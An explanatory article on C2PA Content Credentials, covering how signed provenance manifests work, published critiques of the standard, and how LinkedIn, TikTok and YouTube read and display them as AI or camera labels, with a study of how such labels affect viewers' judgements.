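# How LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube display Content Credentials

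## What a Content Credential is and what a platform can do with it

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany an image, video, audio file or document and state which tool or device produced it, what edits followed, and which company or device signed the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation, writes the technical standard for them. The current version, 2.4, dates from April 2026. In 2024 three large platforms began to show users part of these records. LinkedIn added an icon, TikTok an automatic AI label, and YouTube a notice on some camera footage.

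The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a separate membership group that Adobe leads, promotes Content Credentials and runs an online course on them. It has contributed requirements to the standard but does not write it.

### The record inside an AI-made video

Suppose someone types a prompt into an AI video generator that supports Content Credentials and downloads the result as an MP4 file. Before the download, the generator adds to the file a block of data called a manifest, which holds one Content Credential. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out what a manifest for a newly generated file must contain.

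The manifest contains a set of statements about the file, called assertions. One assertion lists actions, and for a brand-new file the first action is "created". That entry gives the time, the name of the tool and a digital source type, which is a standard value defined by the press standards body IPTC. For a video that a model produced from a text prompt, the value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", meaning that a trained model made the whole thing without existing media as its main input. For mixed cases, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" marks existing material that generative AI has altered, and "compositeSynthetic" marks a composite with at least one AI-made element. A platform that wants to label AI-made uploads automatically can look for these values and ignore the rest of the manifest.

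The generator may also add the name of the model, the degree of human oversight and the prompt, though C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal data. If AI has altered only part of a video, the manifest can record which part. In C2PA's example, AI replaces one speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds, and the manifest gives both the time span and the altered rectangle of the frame.

To link the manifest to the file, the generator then runs the file's bytes through a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short fingerprint. The same bytes always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single byte gives a different one. The generator stores this fingerprint, which C2PA calls a "hard binding", in the manifest. Every standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding.

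The generator then gathers references to all the assertions, including the hash, into a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds. A certificate in the manifest identifies the signer, here the company behind the generator, and lets anyone check the signature. Secure websites and signed PDFs have relied on the same type of certificate for decades (C2PA, 2025). The manifest need not name the person who typed the prompt, since C2PA treats personal identity as optional.

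If that person trims the video in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest. This manifest begins with the action "opened" and identifies the original file as its parent. C2PA prescribes the source type "humanEdits" for a person's edits to an AI-made file. The newest manifest then mentions human edits, while the AI origin is recorded in the older one, so software that reads only the newest manifest will miss the AI origin. C2PA acknowledges in its display guidance that some earlier implementations summarised only the newest manifest, which can hide important history.

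### What a validator checks, and what it cannot

A validator is software that tests a manifest. It recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one to see whether the file has changed. It checks the signature to see whether the manifest has changed since signing. It also checks whether the signer is on a trust list, in practice by tracing the signer's certificate to an authority that C2PA has approved.

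C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) uses "valid" for a credential that passes the first two tests and "trusted" for one that also passes the third. Validators may add other trust lists to C2PA's own, so one tool can trust a signer that another does not. The result "no Content Credentials found" is ambiguous because the tool that made the file may never have written a manifest, or something may have removed the manifest later. Many tools never write one. By mid-May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025.

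None of these results shows whether the content is true. If the generated video showed a bridge collapse that never happened, its credential could still be valid, its signer trusted and every statement in the manifest correct, because the manifest records only that an AI tool made the video at a certain time. A camera can also sign a real recording of a staged scene. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, states that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

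Version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, repeats a founding principle that the standard should make no value judgements about provenance data and should only establish that the data is well formed, untampered and tied to the file. In 2025 C2PA added that the technology is "not a cure-all for misinformation".

The vocabulary can be confusing, though. The specification defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that cryptography can verify as untampered, whereas most people would take an "authentic" video to be one that shows what really happened. C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023) also described the icon as a "signal of trustworthy digital content", but a signature check can't establish that content is trustworthy.

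### The case against the specifications

A harsher criticism grants that provenance is a modest goal and holds that the standard misses even that. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a team based mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 along with real products. They have no quarrel with the underlying cryptography. Their complaint is about how C2PA put the pieces together, and they back it with cases:

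- Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, yet months later Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. A second validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- The team replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without complaint. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so a swap leaves no trace.
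- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left location data outside the part of the file that the hash covers. The team changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one.
- An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

They also object that C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own reports, without examining source code.

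C2PA's 2025 account was published seven months before this critique and covers some of the same issues. The two disagree less about certificate expiry than they seem to. C2PA accepts that a manifest without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires. Signers can prevent this by adding a timestamp at signing or at any time before the certificate expires, but they don't have to, and a manifest without one stays valid only for a short time.

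C2PA's own documents support the critics on two other points. The specification lets the hash cover only part of a file, and version 2.2 explicitly allowed signers to exclude ordinary metadata from the hash, although C2PA's 2025 account says the hash ensures that any change to the file will invalidate the manifest. Version 2.3 requires a validator to reject a certificate it knows to be revoked, but also provides a status code for validators that chose not to check online. The critics say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, and that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

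Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosure or legal evidence. How much this matters to a social platform depends on what it wants to show. The Nikon case is a serious problem for any notice that relies on a camera's signature, as YouTube's does. Young and colleagues, writing from inside the industry, take the compatible view that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results unless its hardware has a secure area for signing.

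The weak point of an AI label is that the manifest can be deleted. Someone who wants to pass off the generated bridge collapse as real can do that instead of forging a timestamp, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal.

### Four things a platform can do with an upload

When a social platform receives the example video, it can do four separate things: read the video's credential, display information from it, keep it in the file that other users receive, and write a new one.

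A platform reads a Content Credential by running a validator on the uploaded file. The platform doesn't have to show viewers the result and may use it only to enforce its own rules on AI content.

A platform displays a Content Credential when it shows some fact from the manifest on screen. The platform can store that fact in its own database and so can still show it if the video file loses its manifest. An AI label on a post may not come from a credential, because platforms can also use other evidence, such as the uploader's declaration.

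To keep the credential, a platform must serve a file whose manifest still validates, so that anyone who downloads the video can check it independently. This is difficult because platforms re-encode uploads, converting them into their own formats and sizes, which changes the bytes that the hash covers.

A platform that writes Content Credentials signs them itself. The standard includes a "transcoded" action for converted copies, and the new manifest can name the original as its parent, so the history continues under the platform's signature. According to C2PA, social platforms commonly serve converted copies without such a manifest. A platform might also write credentials only for videos made with its own AI tools and ignore everyone else's.

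A platform can do any of these without the others, except that it must read a credential before it can show anything from it. So a label on the screen isn't evidence that the downloaded file still carries a credential, and a file can carry a valid credential even if the platform shows nothing. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show validated manifests by default and also let users download the complete manifest details or explore them in other tools.

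If a file loses its manifest, software can sometimes recover it from a stored copy. A generator can save that copy in an online repository and hide an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark, which software can detect and use to look up the copy. A search by visual fingerprint works without a watermark, but it finds near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Both methods work only if someone stored the manifest in advance and someone searches for it.

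### Levels of display and the CR icon

A full manifest would overwhelm most viewers, so C2PA recommends revealing it in four steps. The guidance is voluntary.

| Level | What the viewer gets | For the AI-made video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small sign that a credential is present, with a warning if validation failed | The CR icon, perhaps with a short AI notice |
| 2 | A brief summary | The signer, the date and the fact that AI made the video |
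| 3 | The detailed history | Each recorded edit, and the material that went into the video |
| 4 | All technical data, usually in a separate tool for investigators | Hashes, certificates and validation codes |

The CR icon belongs to the first level. C2PA introduced it on 10 October 2023 after two years of design work, hoping it would become as familiar as the copyright symbol. The icon is a pin, drawn as a circle with a right-angled corner at the lower right, and contains the letters "cr", short for "credentials". Hovering over it should open what C2PA called a "digital nutrition label", which lists the creator or publisher, the tools, the edits and any use of generative AI.

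The icon by itself means only that a valid manifest is present. It looks the same on an AI-made video and on camera footage, so viewers cannot tell from the icon alone which they are watching. The current guidance recommends the icon by default but also accepts other icons or plain text.

C2PA has changed its view of where the icon should go. The 2023 announcement described etching it into images and video, and in its earlier display guidance C2PA considered a partial overlap with the content the most robust placement. In the current version, C2PA tells platforms to keep the indicator entirely off the content to avoid spoofing. That seems right, since anyone can draw the icon onto a picture.

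Because some laws may require visible AI notices, the guidance also allows them at the first level, beside the icon or in its place. It warns that "Made with AI" could describe a wholly generated video or a real one with a small retouch, so a creator who made only the retouch may be unfairly suspected. It also warns of the "implied truth effect", in which viewers who see AI notices on some posts may assume that posts without them are real.

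Platforms also have to decide what to show when validation fails. The specification advises against displaying data from an invalid manifest and requires a warning from anyone who displays it anyway. The display guidance recommends either hiding the manifest or telling the viewer that there is a problem with it if the hash no longer matches. If a platform hides the manifest, viewers cannot tell from the display whether the video ever had a credential.

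## LinkedIn and TikTok: two ways to mark AI-generated posts

LinkedIn puts the CR icon on a post to show that the file has a Content Credential, and clicking the icon opens a summary. TikTok checks the credential for signs of AI and, if it finds any, labels the post "AI-generated". Both platforms began using Content Credentials in May 2024. TikTok announced its label on 9 May, and LinkedIn followed later that month.

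### LinkedIn's icon and panel

The first reports presented LinkedIn's icon as an AI label. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* described a small tag on AI-generated content, and Gamble's *LinkedIn Adopts C2PA Standards to Identify and Tag AI-Generated Content* said LinkedIn would add it to photos and videos in which it detected AI. In November 2024, Kahn's *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems* reported that the icon went on any upload with a Content Credential, so a signed photograph straight from a camera gets the same icon as a picture from an image generator. Either the first reports were too narrow or LinkedIn soon widened the feature. Social Media Today noted at the launch that LinkedIn reads the data in the file and adds the icon automatically, so the person posting doesn't have to declare anything.

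A click opens a panel with a few facts from the manifest. Kahn lists the tool that made the file (a camera model or an AI program), the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and whether AI generated all or part of the content. The field names have changed a little. At launch, Gamble listed "Issued by", "Issued to" and "Issued on" alongside the information about AI. GDPRLocal's *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, a data-protection firm's guide from after August 2026, lists "App or device used", "Created by", "Issued by" and "Issued on".

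"Created by" and "Issued by" can show different names. For an AI-made video of a bridge collapse, "Issued by" would show the company behind the generator, because that company signed the manifest. "Created by" is for the person who made the video, and LinkedIn can fill it in only if the credential includes a name, which the standard doesn't require. None of these descriptions mentions a list of edits, so if AI had replaced one speaker's face for fifteen seconds of a real interview, viewers could learn from the panel that AI made part of the video, but apparently not which part.

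LinkedIn's feature covers video as well as still images, but in 2024 few videos had credentials to show. Kahn looked at the LinkedIn posts of Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs at Synthesia, a company that makes realistic AI avatars. Voica often posted avatar videos, but none had the icon because Synthesia did not add credentials by default, though it had run a pilot with them. Voica explained that the extra processing and storage cost money, customers rarely asked for credentials, and many social platforms stripped them from uploaded videos anyway. When platforms strip credentials, toolmakers have little reason to add them, which leaves platforms with little to display.

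According to GDPRLocal, LinkedIn still describes the feature's rollout as gradual and acknowledges that it cannot identify or label all AI-generated content. GDPRLocal is concerned about privacy because a credential can include a camera's serial number and sometimes a GPS position. The standard signs this data without encrypting it, so anyone who has the file can read it. The firm advises businesses to check what a file's metadata reveals before they post it.

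### What LinkedIn told the Partnership on AI

In November 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, a case study of LinkedIn's display. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, supplied the material by answering a long questionnaire. The case study describes the engineers' task as choosing which technical details would help an audience and working out how small changes in wording would affect what people understood.

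LinkedIn's first problem was that few files carried credentials. Kahn reports that only a few cameras and phones added them by default at the time. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and Adobe's generative tools added them automatically, but some of Adobe's tools let users opt out.

Users were also confused about what "CR" meant. This matters more on LinkedIn than on a platform that spells out its notice, because LinkedIn users have to click the icon to see anything useful, and someone who doesn't recognise it has little reason to click.

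The third problem was the wording. LinkedIn cited Microsoft research which found that switching between "certified", "verified" and "signed by" could significantly change how consumers understood the disclosure. "Signed by" describes what the signer did, while "verified" and "certified" can suggest that somebody checked the picture and found it true, which no validator does. LinkedIn's panel uses "Issued by" instead.

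LinkedIn also named two security weaknesses. A creator can put false metadata into a file and then sign it with a valid signature. Someone can also take a screenshot of LinkedIn's panel, change the text in a photo editor and post the result on another site. This second method copies only the look of the display, so it doesn't require attacking the cryptography. LinkedIn's icon could be imitated in the same way because, according to early reports, it appeared in a corner of the picture itself, where C2PA now advises platforms not to put it.

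### Authorship through Adobe

In autumn 2025 LinkedIn and Adobe also began using the icon to credit photographers. According to Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs*, photographers must attach a credential in Adobe's free Content Authenticity app before uploading the image, because LinkedIn has no tool for adding one. Viewers who click the icon see who made the image, when and with which tools, and whether AI generated or edited any of it. The photographer's name can link to a LinkedIn profile. Adobe's sample card also has links to the creator's accounts on other sites and a request not to train AI models on the work.

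The photographer adds this credential in a separate app after taking the picture, so it records a claim of authorship but can't prove who took the photo. Digital Camera World's term for this, "verified authorship", is therefore too strong. The link to a professional profile does make a false claim riskier, since colleagues and clients can see the name.

People can delete the manifest, and a fingerprint helps only if someone has stored a copy, so the magazine is also unreliable when it says that nobody can simply strip the data out and that even screenshots keep a fingerprint leading back to the creator. LinkedIn has kept the icon, and Adobe's help page lists LinkedIn among the places where viewers can find Content Credentials.

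### TikTok's automatic label

TikTok already labelled content made with its own AI effects. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) announced that from 9 May the platform would also read Content Credentials in uploaded images and videos to recognise and label material from certain outside AI tools, with audio-only posts to follow. ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content* reported that the label would reach all users worldwide within weeks.

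If someone uploads the bridge video to TikTok with its manifest intact, TikTok's systems read the manifest, presumably looking for the source type that marks AI-made media, and add the label. The label shows viewers that AI was involved but omits the generator's name, the signer and the date, which are all in the manifest.

TikTok called itself the first video-sharing platform to implement the technology. Fortune (2024) went further that day, describing it as the first social media company to agree to label AI-generated content this way. In a letter of 24 May to the US senator Mark Warner, TikTok (2024) repeated its claim and explained that it could now read credentials to recognise and label AI content. The claim was based only on reading credentials, as TikTok had not yet begun to write them.

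TikTok promised to attach Content Credentials to its content in "the coming months". These would stay in the file when someone downloaded it. Anyone could then open the download in C2PA's Verify tool to learn whether AI had made it on TikTok, and when, where and how. Other platforms could read the same credentials and apply their own labels.

TikTok has not clearly said when it began attaching Content Credentials. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, an undated page on its Transparency Center, still describes the company as "working to attach" them. By November 2025, TikTok said it would "continue" to add them to AI-generated content made on TikTok, which implies that it had already begun.

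That later wording is also narrower than "TikTok content". It covers videos from TikTok's own AI tools, but not ordinary phone footage or the bridge video, which came from another company's generator. TikTok has promised to read the bridge video's credential and label the post, but not to pass the credential on to people who download the video.

### Creators' labels, and who can remove them

The automatic label supplements an older rule that requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content. The rule had been in place for more than a year before the announcement, and over 37 million creators had used TikTok's labelling tool since the previous autumn. Creators label a post by turning on a setting before they publish it.

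According to TikTok's support page in July 2024, "Creator labeled as AI-generated" meant the creator had turned on the label, while "AI-generated" was a notice TikTok might apply to anything it detected that AI had "created or edited". TikTok required creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. It encouraged them to label other content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited, for example with a face swap or a cloned voice. Misleadingly labelling unaltered footage as AI-generated broke the terms of service.

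Creators can't remove either label once the post is up. According to TikTok's 2024 support page, creators couldn't change their own label after posting. GearBriefly (2026), a guide for online creators, reports that, according to the current page, they can't remove an automatic label either. Blotato, a software vendor, quotes a similar answer from TikTok's Creator Academy, with the qualification "at this time".

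This is hardest on people who used AI lightly. A photographer who removed a lamp post with an AI tool may get the same "AI-generated" label as someone who invented the whole scene, and can't take it off. C2PA warns about this kind of confusion in its guidance. There is some evidence that the label also reduces creators' audiences. Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership on AI's work on media integrity, told Kahn about an earlier case study of Meta's labels, in which users often shunned posts marked "AI-generated" even when the posts were cartoons or had only been edited with AI. TikTok assured creators on its support page that turning on the label would not affect a video's distribution, but that covers only what TikTok does with the post, not how viewers react.

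TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (November 2025) says that the company's labels now show whether they came from TikTok's AI detection, the creator or a TikTok AI tool. Content Credentials are not listed separately, so a viewer may be unable to tell a label based on a signed record from one based on a detection model's estimate.

### The same file on both platforms

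The two designs differ most clearly when someone uploads the same file to both platforms. The table is based on the companies' descriptions and the press accounts above, and shows what happens if both systems work as intended.

| Uploaded file | LinkedIn | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made video with a credential | CR icon; the panel names the tool and signer and attributes the whole video to AI | "AI-generated" label |
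| Real photo with an AI retouch in its credential | CR icon; the panel attributes part of the image to AI | Possibly the same "AI-generated" label |
| Camera photo with a credential and no AI | CR icon; the panel gives the camera model | No AI label |
| AI-made video without a credential | Nothing | A label only if the creator declares the AI or TikTok detects it |

TikTok's approach is better for someone scrolling quickly because "AI-generated" is plain language. LinkedIn's experience with "CR" is a good argument for such wording. TikTok can also label a video that has no credential, whereas LinkedIn has no separate AI label for posts without one and, according to Blotato, only recommends that members disclose their use of AI.

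LinkedIn's approach is better for someone who wants to judge the evidence, because it names the signer and distinguishes retouched images from fabricated ones. It also gives photographers a visible benefit from signing their photos, whereas on TikTok a signed camera photo looks the same as an unsigned one.

### TikTok's watermark and checking tool

If someone downloads the bridge video, strips its manifest and uploads it again, TikTok has no credential to read. TikTok acknowledged in November 2025 that labels of this kind may disappear if people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. To address this, it planned to introduce an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read. Over the following weeks, it would add the watermark to content from its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. If the bridge video had received the watermark on its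 first upload, TikTok could recognise the video on the second upload even without the manifest.

TikTok argues that a watermark only it can read is harder for others to remove, but this also means outsiders can't check it. By contrast, anyone with the file can read or delete a Content Credential.

TikTok's published totals don't show how much of the labelling depends on credentials. The company counted over 1.3 billion videos labelled by November 2025 through creators' labels, its own detection models and Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content in July 2026, also combining several methods. Sina's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), citing TikTok's press release, put it at over 5 billion videos by November 2026. The totals don't show whether the rise reflects more AI content, better detection or wider use of credentials.

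TikTok announced on 10 July 2026 that it would take a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). TikTok was already a member, although the headline suggests otherwise, and C2PA's release of 27 July describes the change as an upgrade from general membership. TikTok will now help guide the standard's technical development.

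On 19 November 2026 TikTok announced a public checking tool. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that anyone can upload an image or video, without a TikTok account, to find out whether TikTok's AI features generated or edited it. Sina adds that the tool looks for Content Credentials and the invisible watermark, which is now called VeraDura. So people outside the company can now check for the watermark, although TikTok still reads it for them.

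EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site, examined a preview of the tool that TikTok had quietly put online over the summer. The preview was designed to recognise AI content only from TikTok and four other apps owned by its parent company, ByteDance: CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit. It accepted images up to 20 MB and videos up to 100 MB. Chen (2026), in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, described the same restriction to these apps at the November launch.

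Even within that range, the tool can miss content. TikTok told preview users that it might fail if a file had lost its metadata, if the watermark had degraded, or if the content was older than these signals. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that the content was made with ByteDance's tools, and it gives no information about whether another company's tools were used. The bridge video came from another company's generator, so the tool isn't designed to identify it, even if TikTok labelled and watermarked the video when it was first posted.

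## YouTube: the "Captured with a camera" label

In October 2024 YouTube began to label signed camera recordings, which TikTok does not do. YouTube adds the notice "Captured with a camera" if a video's Content Credential shows that a camera or other device recorded it and that nobody has since altered the sound or picture. The notice appears under the heading "How this content was made", which viewers see only when they expand the video's description.

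The first video with the notice came from Truepic, a company that makes tools for authenticating photos and videos and helped create C2PA. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube shares the deets about where its videos come from* (2024), Truepic's Jeff McGregor filmed it at the San Diego Zoo's elephant enclosure, the setting of YouTube's first video, and called it the "first-ever end-to-end authenticated video" for the platform. Sherif Hanna, who leads Google's work on C2PA products, wrote that many people had worked towards that day for years. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* was also enthusiastic but conceded that the result could look like just a section of text under a few videos.

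### Why label real footage at all

An AI label means that AI made or changed a video, while the camera label means that a device recorded it and that the sound and picture are as recorded. Many videos fit neither label. For example, someone could slow down a recording of a real speech, without using AI, so that the speaker sounds drunk. The AI label would be wrong, and so would the camera label, because the sound has changed.

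Truepic's *Why labeling authentic media matters* gives such "cheapfakes" as one reason why AI labels are not enough. The other reason is that some AI-made media will always lack a label, because toolmakers adopt credentials slowly, users can remove the labelling from open-source models, and some models exist for misuse. Truepic sells the alternative, labelling authentic media, but the argument is sound. Forgers have a reason to delete a credential that reveals AI, but the owner of a real recording would only lose the camera label by deleting its credential.

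Google has proposed a similar division. Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos* quotes its suggestion to sort media by whether a file has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI". A signed AI video would then be in the same group as a signed camera recording, while an unsigned holiday video would be grouped with a forgery whose credential had been deleted.

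Neither division separates true from false, and Google warns users of its Google Photos app that credentials can't do so either.

### YouTube's conditions, applied to four clips

YouTube sets three conditions for the camera label:

1. The creator must record with a camera, program or phone app that has built-in support for version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard.
2. Nobody may edit the sound or the picture.
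3. The chain of records from the recording to the upload must be unbroken, so that YouTube can trace the video to its original source.

Social Media Today quoted the first two in the same words at the launch, so the rules have changed little since.

If a reporter films a real bridge with a camera that supports Content Credentials and uploads the untouched file, the clip meets all three conditions. It should get the label, provided that YouTube accepts the certificate behind the camera's signature.

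It is unclear whether the video still gets the label if the reporter first trims it or corrects its colours. In one passage, YouTube requires that the video have no edits to sound or visuals, which rules out colour correction. Elsewhere on the same page, it tells creators to avoid "significant alterations" to the video's core nature or content, which suggests that small ones are acceptable. Trimming is even harder to classify because it removes some frames and leaves the rest unchanged. The Independent said at the launch that edited videos could still qualify.

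An edited clip can still have an unbroken chain of records, so the chain doesn't settle whether YouTube will label it. When someone crops a signed video in Google Photos, the app adds the crop to the credential as a non-AI edit and signs the result. Google Photos can then tell users both that a camera captured the video and that someone edited it with non-AI tools. YouTube can only show or omit a single notice. News organisations can also trim long recordings and keep the camera's signature, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, but YouTube doesn't say how it treats these trimmed clips. Creators would be wise to assume that any edit rules out the label, since YouTube defines it as meaning "no edits to sounds or visuals". On that reading, the label suits almost nothing but raw footage, and even a carefully reported documentary with cuts, titles and music couldn't have it.

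Suppose the reporter saves the untouched clip in an app without C2PA support before uploading it. YouTube gives the example of a phone's photo album and warns that saving a file there "may" break the chain. The credentials still validate if the app keeps an exact copy of the file, but not if it compresses the file. YouTube doesn't describe any warning for viewers when the chain breaks, so the clip would presumably look like any other video without the label.

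To make the fourth clip, a forger plays the AI-made bridge collapse on a good monitor, films the screen with a supporting camera and uploads the file unedited. YouTube calls this "air-gapping" and acknowledges the risk. The clip isn't eligible for the label under YouTube's rules because the screen shows synthetic material. But YouTube relies on metadata that the camera writes, and unless the camera recognised the screen, the metadata will record a camera capture. The fake could therefore get the "Captured with a camera" label, which would be literally true.

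YouTube expects manufacturers to keep developing ways to detect a filmed screen but warns that the quality of these methods may vary in the near term. Sony's method is to record 3D depth data with the picture, so that a checker can tell a real scene from a flat monitor. But that check runs on a paid Sony site for news organisations, and Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder doesn't support it. YouTube doesn't mention using depth data, so a newsroom that subscribes to Sony's site might catch a fake that YouTube had labelled "Captured with a camera".

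### Which devices can record eligible video

For the label's first year, creators had to rely on apps such as Truepic's, because no camera maker offered C2PA-compliant video. According to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025), Sony became the first to offer it on 30 October 2025, with five models: the a1 II, a9 III, FX3, FX30 and PXW-Z300. By May 2026 Sony listed eleven models, adding the a1, a7R VI, a7R V, a7S III, a7 V and a7 IV.

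To sign video with these cameras, users also need a licence, which Sony sells to news organisations and the photojournalists who work with them, with wider sales to follow. Most of the models sign only MP4 files at up to 222 megabits per second, and can't sign 8K or slow-motion recordings. Sony supplies a free default certificate for signing but warns that it doesn't guarantee a valid C2PA signature. To be sure of one, users need a certificate that meets a trust list's requirements. YouTube's page on the camera label doesn't specify which certificates qualify, so a photographer using Sony's default one can't know in advance whether an unedited clip will get the label.

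Phones could produce far more eligible footage. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the Pixel 10's camera app would add credentials to every photo, though not to video. On 19 May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* promised video credentials for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 "in the coming weeks". Google's help page for Google Photos described credentials only for photos in March 2026, but covered videos too by November. This fits the promised schedule but doesn't prove that all three generations of phone now sign video.

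Cult of Mac described an unreleased iOS 27 feature, Apple Reference Image, which offers proof from the phone's hardware that a picture is real but apparently doesn't use C2PA. If so, that proof would not meet YouTube's conditions.

There is no public count of videos with the camera label. The short list of devices and the ban on edits suggest that the label is rare.

### AI-made videos and the changes of May 2026

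YouTube also carries over an AI disclosure from a valid credential, again version 2.1 or later, but only if the credential indicates that AI made the entire video. The AI-made bridge collapse qualifies if its manifest is intact, but a real interview in which AI has replaced one speaker's face for fifteen seconds doesn't, even if the manifest records exactly where and when. The interview's creator has to disclose the change themselves, since YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires disclosure of realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't.

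When a disclosure comes from a credential, viewers will often see a line below it that begins "Info from" and names the signer. The line can appear on both camera recordings and AI-made videos. TikTok's label doesn't name the signer, so YouTube gives viewers a little more to judge by. But YouTube's explanation of the line can overstate the signer's role. It describes the signer as the source that "validated the information", when the signer may only be vouching for a record that its own tool wrote.

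For two years, YouTube put most of its AI labels in the expanded description. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that most viewers never look there, and that YouTube displayed labels prominently only on videos about sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance.

On 27 May 2026, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced more visible labels for photorealistic content that AI has made or meaningfully altered. These labels now appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical format. Disclosures for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content stay in the expanded description, so The Next Web was wrong to report that every AI-labelled video would now have a visible marker.

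YouTube also began to label videos automatically when its systems detect significant use of photorealistic AI and the creator hasn't said whether the video uses AI. Creators who think a label is wrong can usually change the disclosure in YouTube Studio, the site's management tool. They can't change it if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo or Dream Screen, or if C2PA metadata indicates that the video is fully AI-generated.

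In the October 2026 version of its help page, YouTube words the last exception more broadly, saying that creators can't change the label on any "content containing C2PA metadata". Read literally, this would prevent the owner of a signed Sony camera recording from correcting the label if YouTube's detector mistook the recording for AI. YouTube probably means the narrower rule in its announcement, but it should say so on the help page.

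Even the narrower rule gives people a reason to delete credentials. Someone who uploads the bridge video with its credential intact gets a permanent label. If they delete the credential first, YouTube's detector may still label the video, but they can remove that label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. YouTube threatens penalties for creators who consistently fail to disclose, including removal of content and suspension from its revenue-sharing programme. It can also manually add a label that the creator can't remove.

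YouTube's announcement dealt only with AI disclosures, and in July 2026 the "Captured with a camera" label was still in the expanded description. Eight days before that announcement, Google had written that identifying authentic, unedited content "can be just as important" as knowing when AI made or edited a file. YouTube's layout doesn't reflect this, because viewers see the AI label without a click but have to expand the description to see the camera label.

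### What viewers conclude from a missing label

YouTube warns that a missing camera label doesn't mean the video has been altered. The creator may simply not have used C2PA technology while filming. A missing AI label is also only weak evidence that a video was made without AI, because creators can choose not to disclose it and detectors can fail. Viewers may still draw conclusions from a missing label.

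In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues measured this for AI labels on still images. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 mock social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, and asked whether they believed the claim. Half the pictures were AI-made and half were human-made, with six true and six false claims in each half. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-made picture. A third group saw the same label with deliberate mistakes on a third of the posts.

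The researchers considered three possible effects. Labels might make people examine every post more carefully, or only the posts with labels, or people might just take a label as a sign that the claim was false. The results fitted the last of these. Compared with the group that saw no labels, people in the two groups with labels:

- rejected more of the false claims that came with AI-made pictures, though the gain was small (people judged 84.9% of them correctly when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't);
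- also rejected more of the true claims that came with AI-made pictures;
- believed more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures, most of which had no label.

For true claims with human-made pictures, labels made no measurable difference.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with the standard statistic d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person believed, FA is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means a person is better at telling true from false. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a very small difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). People kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong.

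Real footage with a false title can mislead YouTube viewers in the same way as a human-made picture with a false claim. For example, a video of an old flood might be presented as today's. An AI label can't help with this, and the camera label wouldn't either, since an unedited recording from a supporting camera qualifies regardless of its title. The recording date would show that the flood is old, and a manifest can contain that date, but YouTube doesn't mention a date in its description of the notice.

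The size of the effect on YouTube is harder to judge. Participants in the study saw still images and were told to look for false claims, and the groups with labels had the labelling system explained to them beforehand. Half the pictures were AI-made, so labels were common. The effect may well be weaker on YouTube, where most videos carry neither label, because people who seldom see labels have less reason to find their absence meaningful. The changes of May 2026 could strengthen it, because viewers can more reasonably expect YouTube to have caught a fake once it puts AI labels in plain view and adds them automatically.

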